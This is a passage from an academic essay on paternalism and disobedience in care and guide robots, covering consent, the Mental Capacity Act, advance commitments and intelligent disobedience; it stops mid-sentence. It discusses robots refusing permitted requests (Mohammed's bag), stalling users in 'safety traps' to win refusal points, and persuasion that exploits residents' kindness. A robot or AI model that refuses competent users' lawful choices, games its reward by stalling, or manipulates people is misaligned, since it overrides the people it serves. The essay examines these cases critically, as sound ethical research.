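Even a full record may not be enough if the robot's manner affects the person's answers. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that social robots undermine informed consent because they trigger instincts that people developed for dealing with living things. A robot that smiles or holds someone's gaze seems friendly and attentive, when it is only displaying an expression or tracking a face. Telling people this may not help, since they also become attached to film characters they know are fictional.

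Berzuk and colleagues cite several experiments as evidence. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script adapted to their cultural background. Another persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first revealing "secrets" of its own. Robots have also led people to pour orange juice over a plant and to take a wrong turn in a simulated evacuation. Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often stage such studies to exaggerate the effect. People in an experiment may also assume that somebody responsible has approved the robot's requests.

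*Responsible Personalisation* reports that people in healthcare studies followed instructions from a physical robot more readily than instructions on a tablet, but that some other studies found no difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart or a smart speaker.

The comparison with films also weakens the argument. Someone who cries at a film can still decide to leave the cinema, so an emotional response does not by itself prevent a free choice. Nurses use charm too, and a patient who likes her nurse can still consent. Berzuk and colleagues offer a partial answer: people expect influence to be mutual. A nurse can be moved by a patient's distress, but the robot only appears to be.

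If they are right, a resident's "yes" is more doubtful than her "no". Someone who turns down a likeable machine urging her to come has probably made up her mind. The resident who did not want to burden the robot is an exception, because her reason for walking back alone rests on a false belief that its friendly manner may have encouraged. The robot should tell her that it does not get tired and then ask again. This is a very mild form of soft paternalism, since it only corrects a mistake.

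The risk grows when a robot learns how to persuade a particular person. Caregivers and therapists in the Swiss study wanted the robot to adapt its tactics to each resident, as experienced staff do. But if it learned that one woman gives in when it sounds disappointed, and used that to persuade her, it would be exploiting her kindness. *Responsible Personalisation* distinguishes behaviour that a robot adapts by itself from customisation, in which the user chooses the settings. With customisation, a resident could set the robot to remind her once and never argue.

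### The Mental Capacity Act as a decision rule

Consent and refusal both depend on capacity. Sarathy and colleagues describe a legal approach that presumes that whole groups lack it, including children, people with mental disorders and people who are drunk. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 gives a designer a more precise rule because it requires capacity to be judged one decision at a time. The Act covers England and Wales and mostly applies to people aged 16 and over.

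Under the Act, others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They must first take all practicable steps to help her decide, and they may not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity only if, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, she cannot do at least one of four things:

- understand the relevant information
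- retain it long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate her decision by any means

The resident's lack of capacity must be proved on the balance of probabilities, and neither her age nor a diagnosis such as dementia is enough to prove it. If she lacks capacity, anyone who decides for her must act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work equally well.

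A machine could check some of this:

| Part of the Act | What a machine could check | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of capacity | That nobody has told it to restrict her without recording an assessment for this decision | Deciding whether there is real reason for doubt |
| Help to decide | That it has explained the choice in her language, at a volume she can hear | Finding out what else would help her |
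| Unwise decisions | That a refusal alone never counts as incapacity | Judging whether an uncharacteristic refusal has a medical cause |
| Understanding and retaining | Whether she can repeat the main points, and still can a few minutes later | Judging whether she understands what she is repeating |
| Using or weighing | Whether she mentions the main consequences | Judging whether she can take them into account |
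| Communicating | Whether she can answer by speech, gesture or button | Interpreting unusual or inconsistent signals |
| Best interests | Whether staff have recorded her wishes and consulted the right people | Making the judgement |
| Less restrictive option | Whether any milder action remains untried | Judging whether it would work as well |

Deciding about therapy requires little information. A resident with dementia who says "I know it's for my legs, but I'm worn out" seems to understand what the session is for and to be weighing that against her tiredness. She may forget the conversation by supper, but she needs to remember it only long enough to decide.

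Walking back alone is a separate decision that depends on different information. For example, she would need to understand that one of the doors on the way leads to a road. She might have capacity to refuse therapy but not to decide to walk back alone, or the other way round, so a robot that stored a single entry for "has capacity" would apply the law wrongly.

The Act also gives foolish choices more protection than Feinberg does. He would detain someone taking a manifestly unreasonable risk while others checked that the choice was voluntary. Under the Act's code of practice, a dangerous or uncharacteristic decision may raise concern, but the person is still presumed to have capacity in the meantime. The Act's wording contains no sliding scale. It accounts for serious harm by requiring the person to understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of her choice.

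A robot with a current language model could hold most of the conversation needed for such an assessment, but it could wrongly conclude that a resident lacks capacity or that she has it. A stroke can take away someone's speech and leave her understanding intact, so she might fail a spoken test that she would pass by pointing at pictures. Someone else might talk fluently about the risks but be unable to use that information to decide. The robot's result should therefore prompt a human assessment and never replace one. The Act protects carers who have taken reasonable steps to establish whether the person has capacity, and who reasonably believe that she lacks it and that what they are doing is in her best interests. A person must hold these beliefs, though a robot's observations can support them.

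Therapy is seldom urgent, so there is usually time for an assessor to come. If the assessor finds that the resident cannot make this decision, her refusal still counts. The Act requires whoever decides for her to consider her present feelings as well as her past wishes, beliefs and values, and to consult those who care for her where practicable. Carers may restrain her only if they reasonably believe it necessary to prevent harm to her, and only in proportion to how likely and how serious that harm is. Restraint includes restricting her movement even if she does not resist, so a robot parked across her doorway could count, and one missed session could hardly justify it.

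### Autonomy above safety

The Act settles who decides, but a designer must still choose which value the robot should promote when safety and autonomy conflict. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, rank autonomy above every other value, including safety and social contact. They argue that an older person is no less an adult than a younger one. A middle-aged man who depends on his daughter for meals and laundry may still choose friends she dislikes, and many younger people are forgetful or have trouble moving about without losing the right to make their own mistakes. They even suggest that the user may have to decide what counts as an emergency.

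Their argument concerns people who have capacity and live in their own homes. Its main reason, that a person has her own life to lead, applies wherever she lives. A care home differs because staff have to share their time among many residents. That may justify refusing to rearrange the therapist's day for a resident who changes her mind, but it does not justify taking her to a session she has declined.

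Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. This argument gives only weak support for forcing a resident to attend physiotherapy. She will have more choices next year if she keeps walking, but missing any one session does little harm, so forcing her to attend it would achieve very little. The harm becomes serious only if she refuses for months, and by then she has shown that her decision is settled. The argument does give the robot a reason to ask again next week and to tell her if her walking is getting worse. It gives more support to a short restriction when an infection has temporarily confused her, but then her capacity is already in doubt and a soft paternalist would also accept the restriction.

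Sharkey and Sharkey warned of a slippery slope that begins with physical restraint. Staff shortages are a reason to expect that slide. As the resident walks back from therapy, a robot could accompany her, follow at a distance, tell staff that she is on her way, or block the corridor. Once the home owns the robot, blocking her may take less staff time than sending someone to walk with her.

A home can guard against this by leaving restraint off the robot's list of actions, or by requiring a named member of staff to authorise it each time. But a total ban would prevent the robot from stopping a confused resident who is about to walk into traffic when nobody else is near. A robot that closed the door and called for help would be acting like Mill's passer-by at the bridge. It would hold the door only until a person arrived, which is very different from deciding that the resident may not go out.

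### The disability critique

Some critics of assistive robots think problems arise long before a robot blocks anyone's way. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) describes María, who has had a stroke and has difficulty with her memory, vision and balance. She lives alone and has refused both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would send him alerts about her health. María finds it unnecessary and insists that she can look after herself.

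Ghosh and colleagues argue that the robot's mere presence would be paternalistic if Matthew imposed it on her, and so would every alert sent without her consent. They call this robot-mediated paternalism because people designed the robot to act as it does. Their definition covers any robot action meant to benefit a user who does not want it or does not know its purpose. This is broader than override, because someone unaware of a nudge has not refused it. Their examples range from a robot that nudges its user towards healthy recipes to one that physically removes unhealthy food.

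Ghosh and colleagues are most concerned with ableist paternalism, which treats a disability as sufficient reason to take over. It can affect a robot's design as well as its behaviour. Stair-climbing wheelchairs, for instance, are impressive but impractical, and leave buildings as inaccessible as before. They therefore look at three levels: power inequalities between the people involved, the design process, and the robot's interactions with its user.

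The design process matters because a robot can accept every refusal and still be built around what other people want residents to do. The Swiss therapy robot is an example. It was meant to get residents to therapy on time and reduce the staff's workload. Residents then told the researchers that they wanted a say in which of its services they used, and some might have preferred a robot that took them to the garden.

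Ghosh and colleagues' critique leaves open what Matthew should do about María. They accept that good care sometimes means overriding a decision, as when someone with dementia is in danger. María's memory problems may or may not affect her capacity to refuse the robot, and her diagnosis can't show whether they do. The critique is most useful for testing Matthew's reasons. If he would not force a robot on a forgetful friend of his own age who faced the same risk, he should ask himself why he would force one on his mother.

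A robot that treats everyone alike can reduce prejudice only if its rules are fair. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* reports the argument that such a machine may avoid the biases of human carers, but a rule that required an escort for everyone in a wheelchair would apply the same prejudice every time.

Several recent works ask designers to give disabled people more control. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) says they should ask whether disabled people get to decide, as well as whether they can do something. A robot may enable a resident to reach therapy without a nurse, but she lacks authority over it if she cannot send it away. Savage and Curran (2023) worked with disabled co-researchers, who raised questions about who controls a robot's design, its purpose and the personal data it collects. Savage and Curran call for disabled people to take part from the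 earliest stage.

Including people whose capacity is in doubt takes extra work. Cruz-Sandoval, Murakami and colleagues (2025) know of no earlier work in which people with mild cognitive impairment and early dementia took part in developing and programming robots, and *PODER* offers a framework to help them do so. In a care home, residents could start with the rule for refusals. While they are still able to make these decisions, they could choose how many times the robot may ask, what it may say to persuade them and whom it may tell.

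## A drinker asks a care robot for a drink: earlier wishes against present ones

People who choose a robot's rules in advance may later want the opposite. Alcohol makes this likely, since someone who resolves in the morning to stop drinking may want whisky by the evening.

In February 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that studies robot design and policy, asked the public about a 68-year-old alcoholic called Emma. Her age and poor health prevent her from cooking or fetching things, so a care robot does both for her. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink.

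### Whose robot is it?

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses. Respondents chose whether the robot should obey always, often, sometimes or never, once for a robot that Emma owned and once for one that someone else owned. They answered the same questions about Jack, a severely obese man of 42 who has had a stroke and asks his robot for junk food.

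In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Almost half of those who answered "always" for the patient's own robot switched to "never" when someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly.

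The respondents were visitors to a robotics website who chose to take part, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion. Each person answered both versions, which may have made them notice the change of owner and exaggerated its effect. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), which launched the poll, mentioned hospitals and relatives as possible owners. The results combine them as "someone else", so it is unclear whether people would give a hospital more say than a relative.

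A robot's owner has some say over what it is used for. A hospital that lends Emma a robot can decide that the robot will not carry alcohol. But Emma cannot fetch a bottle herself, so that decision is also about her drinking, and owning the robot does not give the hospital authority over that. A daughter who buys her mother a robot does not gain that authority either. If ownership gave such authority, whether a woman with a given illness could drink would depend on whether she could afford her own robot.

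Slavkovik and colleagues call a robot's refusal to bring an alcoholic owner a beer a "clash of autonomy", and place it among the refusals that are most acceptable for a person to reject. They also ask whose robot it is when an order might damage it, but ownership matters less here because fetching a beer does the robot no harm.

The Andersons give the doctor a larger role. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. His doctor may have told the robot to contact her if he drinks heavily, because this could be a sign of depression or interact dangerously with his medicines. In that case, they say, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine. The danger from the medicines is a good reason to warn him, but a competent patient may ignore his doctor's advice.

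The three glasses he has already drunk are a better reason for refusing, because alcohol makes a choice less voluntary on Feinberg's account. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) retells a case of Millar's in which drunkenness is a stronger reason to refuse, because Mia, an injured alcoholic, is already very drunk when she asks her robot for more. A soft paternalist could refuse Mia until she was sober and still serve Emma, since nothing in the poll suggests that Emma is drunk.

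### An instruction from last month

Suppose that last month, after a week without alcohol, Emma told the robot to refuse if she asked for a drink. This is an advance commitment, an instruction that asks others to refuse or override a later choice. The robot no longer has to rely on its owner's wishes or the doctor's advice, because Emma herself has told it to refuse.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus makes a commitment of this kind. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song is deadly, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore his later pleas.

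Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, called Ulysses contracts (after Odysseus's Latin name) or self-binding directives. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2023), people with bipolar disorder can spend large sums during a manic episode and later regret it, but the law usually allows compulsory admission only when there is a risk of significant harm to health. In a directive, a patient can describe early signs that a partner or friend would notice, and ask to be admitted when they appear. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* says that a member of the treatment team also signs the directive, and that the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

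Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons that 565 people with bipolar disorder gave in a UK survey. Of these, 463 (82%) favoured self-binding directives and 65 (12%) rejected them. Among the supporters, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking, while 40% of those who rejected the directives said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. Only about 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, so supporters may have been more likely to reply.

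The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008, though few people use it. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. The policy expert said simply having a directive had sometimes been enough to keep people in voluntary treatment. This is encouraging for Emma, because a reminder of what she decided might be all she needs. However, the study did not include patients who had decided against a directive.

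Emma's commitment is harder to justify than one made to guard against mania, because mania can take away a person's capacity to decide about treatment, while Emma may crave a drink and still understand exactly what it will do to her. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that people have also proposed these contracts for substance use, and that they would usually take effect while the patient was probably still legally competent.

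### Which wish expresses her autonomy?

One argument for holding Emma to her instruction comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will, as summarised in Pomona College course notes. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about what one wants to want. An unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force "other than his own" made him take it. For Frankfurt, people have free will when the desire they act on is the one they want to act on. If Emma is an unwilling drinker, the robot's refusal helps her act on the desire she wants to act on.

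This argument depends on what Emma wants tonight. If she has stopped minding that she drinks, her first-order and second-order desires agree, and Frankfurt's account gives the robot no reason to refuse. The robot could ask her whether she still wants it to hold her to her instruction, but a craving may affect that answer too. Frankfurt's account also does not show that anyone else may interfere with an unwilling addict, and the robot's permission comes instead from Emma's instruction.

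In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about seat belts) defends the authority of earlier decisions. He rejects the view that autonomy matters only because people are the best judges of their own interests, arguing that smokers who think they should stop are still entitled to smoke. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole lives by their own values. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, but decisions they made earlier about their care can still carry authority, which he calls precedent autonomy.

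Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If he is competent when he pleads for blood, doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow, because his plea is a new exercise of autonomy that cancels the document. But if an accident has deranged him and he would recover his competence after the transfusion, giving him the blood would violate his autonomy.

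Dworkin's view gives Emma's commitment little force, although people often cite him in support of earlier wishes. He holds that giving in to temptation can itself be an exercise of autonomy, so on his view the robot should bring Emma whisky if she asks for it while sober. The commitment might bind her once she was as drunk as Mia, but by then she would already have had the first drink, the one she wanted the robot to refuse.

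Some philosophers would enforce a commitment even against a competent refusal. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, point out that competence comes in degrees, so an earlier decision may deserve more weight than a later one that is only just competent. The stakes also differ greatly. The Witness would die if doctors held him to his document, whereas Emma would lose an evening's drinking and could still cancel her instruction the next day. Someone could accept Dworkin's answer about the transfusion and still think the robot should make Emma wait.

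Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, gives more weight to the present person. She and Dworkin disagree about Margo, a woman with advanced dementia described in *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024). Margo happily spends hours looking at the same magazines and enjoys her food. Before she became ill, she said she did not want anything to prolong her life if she developed advanced dementia. Now she has pneumonia, which antibiotics could easily cure. Dworkin thinks respect for her autonomy requires letting her die, though he allows that there may be other reasons to treat her. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that carers should sometimes disregard such directives while patients can still enjoy their lives.

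Dresser argues partly from evidence that people predict their own futures badly. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she cites research showing that people often overestimate how much illness will reduce their well-being. In *Bioethical Issues of Aging II* (2004), the transcript of a bioethics council meeting, she adds that people's preferences change without their noticing. She also describes a study in which dialysis patients wrote directives in case they developed dementia. Only a third wanted others to follow the directives strictly. Another third wanted to give their families and doctors some leeway, and the rest wanted them to ignore the directives completely. Foster, a physician at the meeting, replied that ignoring what a patient had said while competent was in one sense a "violent assault on her autonomy".

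Dresser's evidence is weaker against Emma's commitment than against Margo's. A healthy person has to imagine dementia, but Emma knows from repeated experience what it is like to be sober and to be drunk. She can also say tomorrow whether the robot was right to refuse, which Margo never can. But the dialysis study is a good reason to ask Emma how strictly she wants the robot to follow her instruction. Both sides also give the robot a reason not to invent a commitment for her. Dworkin insists that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the situation, so a daughter's belief that her mother would want to stop drinking is not enough.

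### Emma's commitment as a rule

The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* is a useful model because it covers substance use as well as mental illness. People must state in the directive whether they want to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. They need a notary or two witnesses, who cannot be relatives, people treating them or anyone who would profit from the treatment. A directive can authorise at most 14 days in hospital in any 21-day period. If someone with capacity later refuses a treatment they had agreed to, they waive that part of the directive, but the rest stays in force.

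Emma could make her commitment with a similar witness, to guard against pressure from her family, and give the robot these instructions:

1. For the next 30 days, if I ask for an alcoholic drink, refuse and remind me that this was my decision.
2. If I ask to cancel this commitment, keep to it until ten the next morning, then ask me again. If I still want to cancel, end it at once, whatever my reason.
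3. If I want a drink on one particular occasion, treat my request in the same way, but keep the commitment for other days.
4. If I seem seriously ill, call for medical help immediately.
5. Do not remove my bottles, hold me back or stop visitors from bringing me a drink.
6. After 30 days, obey me again unless I have renewed the commitment while sober.

Suppose Emma relapses. At nine in the evening she asks for whisky, and when the robot refuses, she tells it to cancel the commitment. She has to wait 13 hours. The wait is an override because she has no other way to get the drink. On Dworkin's view, it violates her autonomy if she is competent. The best defence is that she chose the delay herself, knowing what her evenings were like. A 24-hour delay would work less well because the robot would ask her again at nine the next evening, when the craving might have returned.

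A fixed delay also means that the robot does not have to judge whether she is sober. It could easily get this wrong and might keep postponing her request. But if a visitor has brought her wine, she could still be drunk at ten. She could ask a nurse to check on her before the commitment ends, if the nurse comes that morning.

If even one night seems too long, Emma could choose a weaker restriction. One respondent to the Robohub poll suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey.

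A sincere change of mind is easier to handle. If Emma decides on Thursday that she would like champagne at her granddaughter's wedding on Saturday, she can confirm this on Friday morning, and the robot will bring her a glass without assessing her reasons. She can also plan a relapse a day ahead, but she asked the robot to help her resist impulses, not to take over the decision for good. The arrangement should also expire each month so that Emma has to decide again, because if Dresser is right that people do not notice their preferences changing, she may never think of cancelling it.

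People who are dependent on alcohol can have seizures and delirium, which are sometimes fatal, if they stop drinking suddenly. If Emma is shaking and confused on her second night without a drink, a robot with only the first instruction would keep refusing her whisky and do nothing else. The fourth instruction makes it call for help, so a doctor can decide how to treat her. Because of this risk, she should also get medical advice before the commitment starts.

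### A resident asks for his bag

A robot has less justification for refusing someone who has made no such commitment. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) describe such a robot in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, an entry for a robotics conference competition. Mohammed, who lives in a care home, has breathing problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room.

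The robot reasons in five steps, which Paster and colleagues take from earlier work inspired by guide dogs:

| Step | What the robot does | In Mohammed's case |
|---|---|---|
| Global objectives | Applies aims that stay constant | Protect his physical and mental health |
| Local objectives | Works out what he wants now | He wants to relax |
| Plan recognition | Works out how he means to achieve it | It offers him gum that is already in the room; he insists on the bag, so it concludes that he wants to smoke |
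| Consistency check | Compares his plan with the global objectives | Smoking would harm his lungs, though a refusal might worsen his depression |
| Mediation | Looks for a way to resolve the conflict | It refuses to fetch the bag and suggests meditation, gum or talking to a nurse |

The third step is the weakest because the robot knows of only gum, meditation and smoking as ways to relax. Once Mohammed turns down the gum, it takes his insistence on having the bag as evidence that he wants a cigarette. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone he wants to use. If so, asking more firmly for the bag would make the robot more confident that he wanted to smoke.

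The robot also relies on two sources of authority, the home's ban on smoking and the aim its designers gave it of protecting Mohammed's health. The harm principle can support the ban because smoke and fire endanger other residents, but the ban does not stop Mohammed from having his own bag. Paster and colleagues admit that their framework leaves designers to decide when a robot should disobey, and that Mohammed might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. Nothing in the case suggests that he lacks the capacity to make that choice, so refusing for the sake of his health is hard paternalism.

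Under the proposed replies, the robot would tell a visitor who asked for the same thing that smoking is not allowed, but Mohammed might hear only "Sorry Mohammed but I cannot do that", followed by the suggestions. The gentler wording is meant to protect his mental health, but it hides the robot's guess about the cigarettes, so he cannot correct it. Paster and colleagues propose testing people's reactions in simulations and role-play, but they report no results.

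The robot could ask Mohammed what he wants from the bag. If he wants his phone, there is no conflict. If he wants his cigarettes, it could bring the bag, remind him that he may not smoke indoors and tell staff if he lights one. If he had asked the robot last month to keep cigarettes from him, it would have his authority to refuse to bring them, but it should still fetch his phone.

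## A guide robot refuses to cross the road: justified disobedience

The five steps a robot followed in refusing to fetch Mohammed's bag come from research on guide dogs, whose refusals are much easier to defend. A blind handler stops at a kerb, listens to the traffic and says "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to her path. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, her dog watches for cars that are turning or running a red light, and disobeys until it is safe to cross. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience.

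Guide dogs learn to refuse commands only after they have learned to obey them. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) describes an exercise in which the handler says "forward" as a silent electric scooter goes by, and trainers praise the dog if it waits. Handlers then have to keep practising the skill with the dog. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) recommends a drill for every walk. At a quiet side road, the handler says "forward" when a car is about to pull in front of her. If the dog stays put, she praises it gently. If it moves off, she pulls back on the handle and says "No, watch!" Some dogs become so wary that they "stick" at kerbs, and she then stops the drill for a few days.

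In training, a handler orders her guide dog to cross when she wants it to refuse, which shows that she accepts this kind of disobedience. On a real road, she wants to get across alive, and the dog may see a car that she cannot hear. Her order then rests on a mistake about the traffic, like that of the man in Mill's example who does not know that a bridge is unsafe, so refusing it serves her own goal. She also chose to work with a dog that she knew would sometimes disobey. The dog does not override her choice, because it only declines to lead, and she can still let go of the harness and step out. She could also go on alone if the dog refused to take her to a pub because drinking is bad for her, but that refusal would not correct a mistake about the facts, serve her goal or be something she had agreed to.

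### From refusing to taking control

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that machines should be able to disobey in this way too, and sorts disobedience into six levels by how independently the machine works.

| Level | How independent the machine is | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | A factory arm stops because its motor is faulty, which only looks like disobedience |
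| 1 | It supports what a person does | A grammar checker corrects a mistake without asking first |
| 2 | It does some well-defined tasks alone | A guide dog refuses to step into the road; a robot vacuum cleaner refuses to carry on when a small animal is in its path |
| 3 | It works alone in some conditions | A guide dog pulls its handler away from an obstacle; a surgical robot pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
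| 4 | It works alone within set limits | A self-driving car breaks the speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis |
| 5 | Completely | A system that runs a farm switches to a kind of plant outside its original mission |

At level 2 the machine refuses by withholding its help, whereas at level 3 it takes control and temporarily decides what happens to the person.

However, the levels don't reliably show how much control a person loses. Mirsky defines level 1 as letting the user accept or reject each correction, but one of the examples is a grammar checker that changes a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This overrides the user's choice at a level meant only for support. The speeding car at level 4 breaks a rule that its passenger didn't set, and may be doing exactly what the passenger wants.

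Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, propose a guide robot that would do more than refuse. Handlers say "hop up" to get a stalled dog moving, and guide dogs learn to ignore the command when moving would be dangerous. Mirsky and Stone want the robot to ignore it too, and to use a reasonable amount of force to stop the handler from carrying out a dangerous plan. Using force would be an override, which soft paternalism supports while the handler does not know that a car is coming, but not once she knows and has decided to cross anyway.

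Mirsky would also have the robot think ahead. If the next turn its handler asks for is safe but leads to a crossing she cannot safely manage, the robot would propose another route and leave the choice to her. But it would then have to judge her abilities as well as the traffic, and she may know her abilities better than it does.

As a safeguard, Mirsky wants human designers to keep ultimate control over when a machine may disobey, but this gives the handler no say.

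### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the situation at the kerb as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The handler is the leader and the guide is the follower. In each round the handler proposes a step. They take the step if the guide obeys and stay where they are if it disobeys. The game ends when the handler reaches her goal or comes to harm.

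Every step either reaches the goal, harms the handler or does neither. The guide can tell all three kinds apart. The handler recognises a step that reaches the goal, but among the others she cannot tell the harmful from the harmless. The payoffs are:

| Proposed step | Guide obeys | Guide disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Handler +1, guide 0 | Handler 0, guide −1 |
| Harms the handler | Handler −1, guide −1 | Handler 0, guide +1 |
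| Neither | Handler 0, guide 0 | Handler 0, guide −1 |

The guide receives no reward for reaching the goal. Hornig and Mirsky see this as an advantage because a designer can build a guide for safety alone, without having to give it the handler's destination.

With one round to play, the guide's best strategy is to disobey harmful steps and obey all others. (One sentence in the paper says the guide should disobey harmless steps too, but the accompanying formula and the payoffs show that it should obey them.) The handler's best strategy is to propose a step that reaches the goal, if there is one. If no step reaches the goal, her payoff is 0 whatever she proposes.

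Longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps, which are sets of places from which no step reaches the goal and every harmless step leads to another place in the set. A guide in a trap can keep collecting points for refusing harmful steps while the handler makes no progress. Hornig and Mirsky argue that she can avoid this by persistently proposing steps towards the goal, since the guide loses a point each time it refuses a good step. They conclude that if a safe path exists, with optimal play she reaches her goal in a finite number of rounds. If none exists, the guide keeps her safe but she never reaches the goal.

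A small example shows how this works. A handler at a street corner wants to reach a bakery. On her left is an open trench. On her right is a crossing, from which she can walk straight to the bakery. She does not know which way is dangerous. The solution starts from the last move and works backwards:

1. At the crossing, she proposes walking to the bakery. Refusing would cost the guide a point and obeying costs it nothing, so it obeys and she gets 1.
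2. At the corner, if she proposes going right, the guide obeys for the same reason.
3. If she proposes going left, the guide gains a point by refusing and would lose one by obeying, so it refuses.
4. After a refusal she knows that left is harmful, so she proposes going right.

The handler reaches the bakery whichever way she tries first. The guide ends with 1 point if she first tried to go toward the trench and 0 if she didn't. It cannot score higher by refusing both directions, because if she alternated between them, it would lose a point for every point it gained.

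Now suppose there is a second trench straight ahead, and the handler tries the three directions in turn until the guide accepts one. Each time she goes through all three, a guide that always refuses gains two points for its correct refusals and loses one for its wrong refusal, so its score rises without limit. If it lets her go right, it earns at most two points before the game ends. The highest-scoring guide therefore keeps her at the corner for ever, although a safe path exists. Hornig and Mirsky's general conclusion fails here because it assumes that she proposes steps that lead to the goal, and she cannot tell which steps do. A designer could solve the problem by giving no points for a correct refusal and keeping the penalties for wrong decisions, so that stalling always loses points.

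The environment in the game also never changes, so a harmful step stays harmful. At a real kerb, an order that the guide refused can become safe a few seconds later, once the car has passed. An order can also become dangerous after the guide has begun to obey it. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge this limit and suggest studying environments that change in later work.

The game also leaves out the mistake that guide dogs are there to catch. A real handler says "forward" because she thinks she can cross safely. In the game, she always recognises a step that reaches the goal, so she is never wrong about this. The game also doesn't allow for a handler who knows about the trench and would rather climb through it than miss the bakery's closing time, and it makes the guide's refusal final.

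### Reasons for refusing, and a way to insist

In Slavkovik and colleagues' account of responsible non-compliance, a machine must justify each refusal, and there must be a chain of command through which a user with the right authority can override it. Whether the user can override a particular refusal depends on the machine's reason for it. The examples below adapt their categories to a guide robot.

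| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user insist? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | The battery is empty | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | The steps ahead are icy | Yes |
| It is unsafe for others | The path is full of small children and the robot is heavy | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | Deep water would ruin its motors | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | She wants to cross an empty road against a red light | Yes |
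| It is inefficient | Another robot is already on its way to do the job | In an emergency |

The user has to accept liability and, if the robot's objection is legal or ethical, debate that objection with the robot. The robot has to explain why it could not have decided otherwise. When it refuses on safety grounds, it does this by giving the user its analysis of the danger.

Slavkovik and colleagues give conflicting answers on whether a user may accept a risk to herself, but the answers can both be right if they depend on whether the robot has time to consult her. When their guide robot refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light, it cannot explain the danger and hear her answer before the car arrives, and it has no reason to refuse once the car has gone. If steps are icy, the robot has time to describe the ice and let her decide.

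Making the user accept liability is harder to defend. If manufacturers escaped liability whenever a user insisted on crossing, they would have a reason to make their robots refuse often. A blind commuter would then take on a legal risk every morning that a sighted commuter does not. Liability should pass to the user only for dangers that the robot has described correctly.

### Two earlier approaches

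The idea that a robot should check an order before accepting it is older. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five checks:

1. Does the robot know how to do it?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to obey this person?
5. Would obeying break any ethical or other norm?

They programmed some of this into Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons also used. The robot stood at the edge of a raised surface, and a person told it to walk forward. It declined because its sonar detected no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot agreed to walk.

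Two rules produced this behaviour. The robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to refuse, and it may refuse anything that could harm someone, including itself. The promise acted as a defeater by cancelling the rule that walking off an edge causes harm. The robot could also distinguish a supervisor, whom it obeys in most things, from an administrator, who can give orders that a supervisor cannot.

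The robot relied on the promise without checking it, which was acceptable because only the robot could fall. A guide robot should not accept "I'll be fine" so easily from a handler who has not been told about the car. Briggs and Scheutz presented the exchange as a demonstration and left tests with users for later.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked a different question: whether a robot could serve a person better by working out what she wants than by doing what she says. In their model, the value of an action *a* to her is

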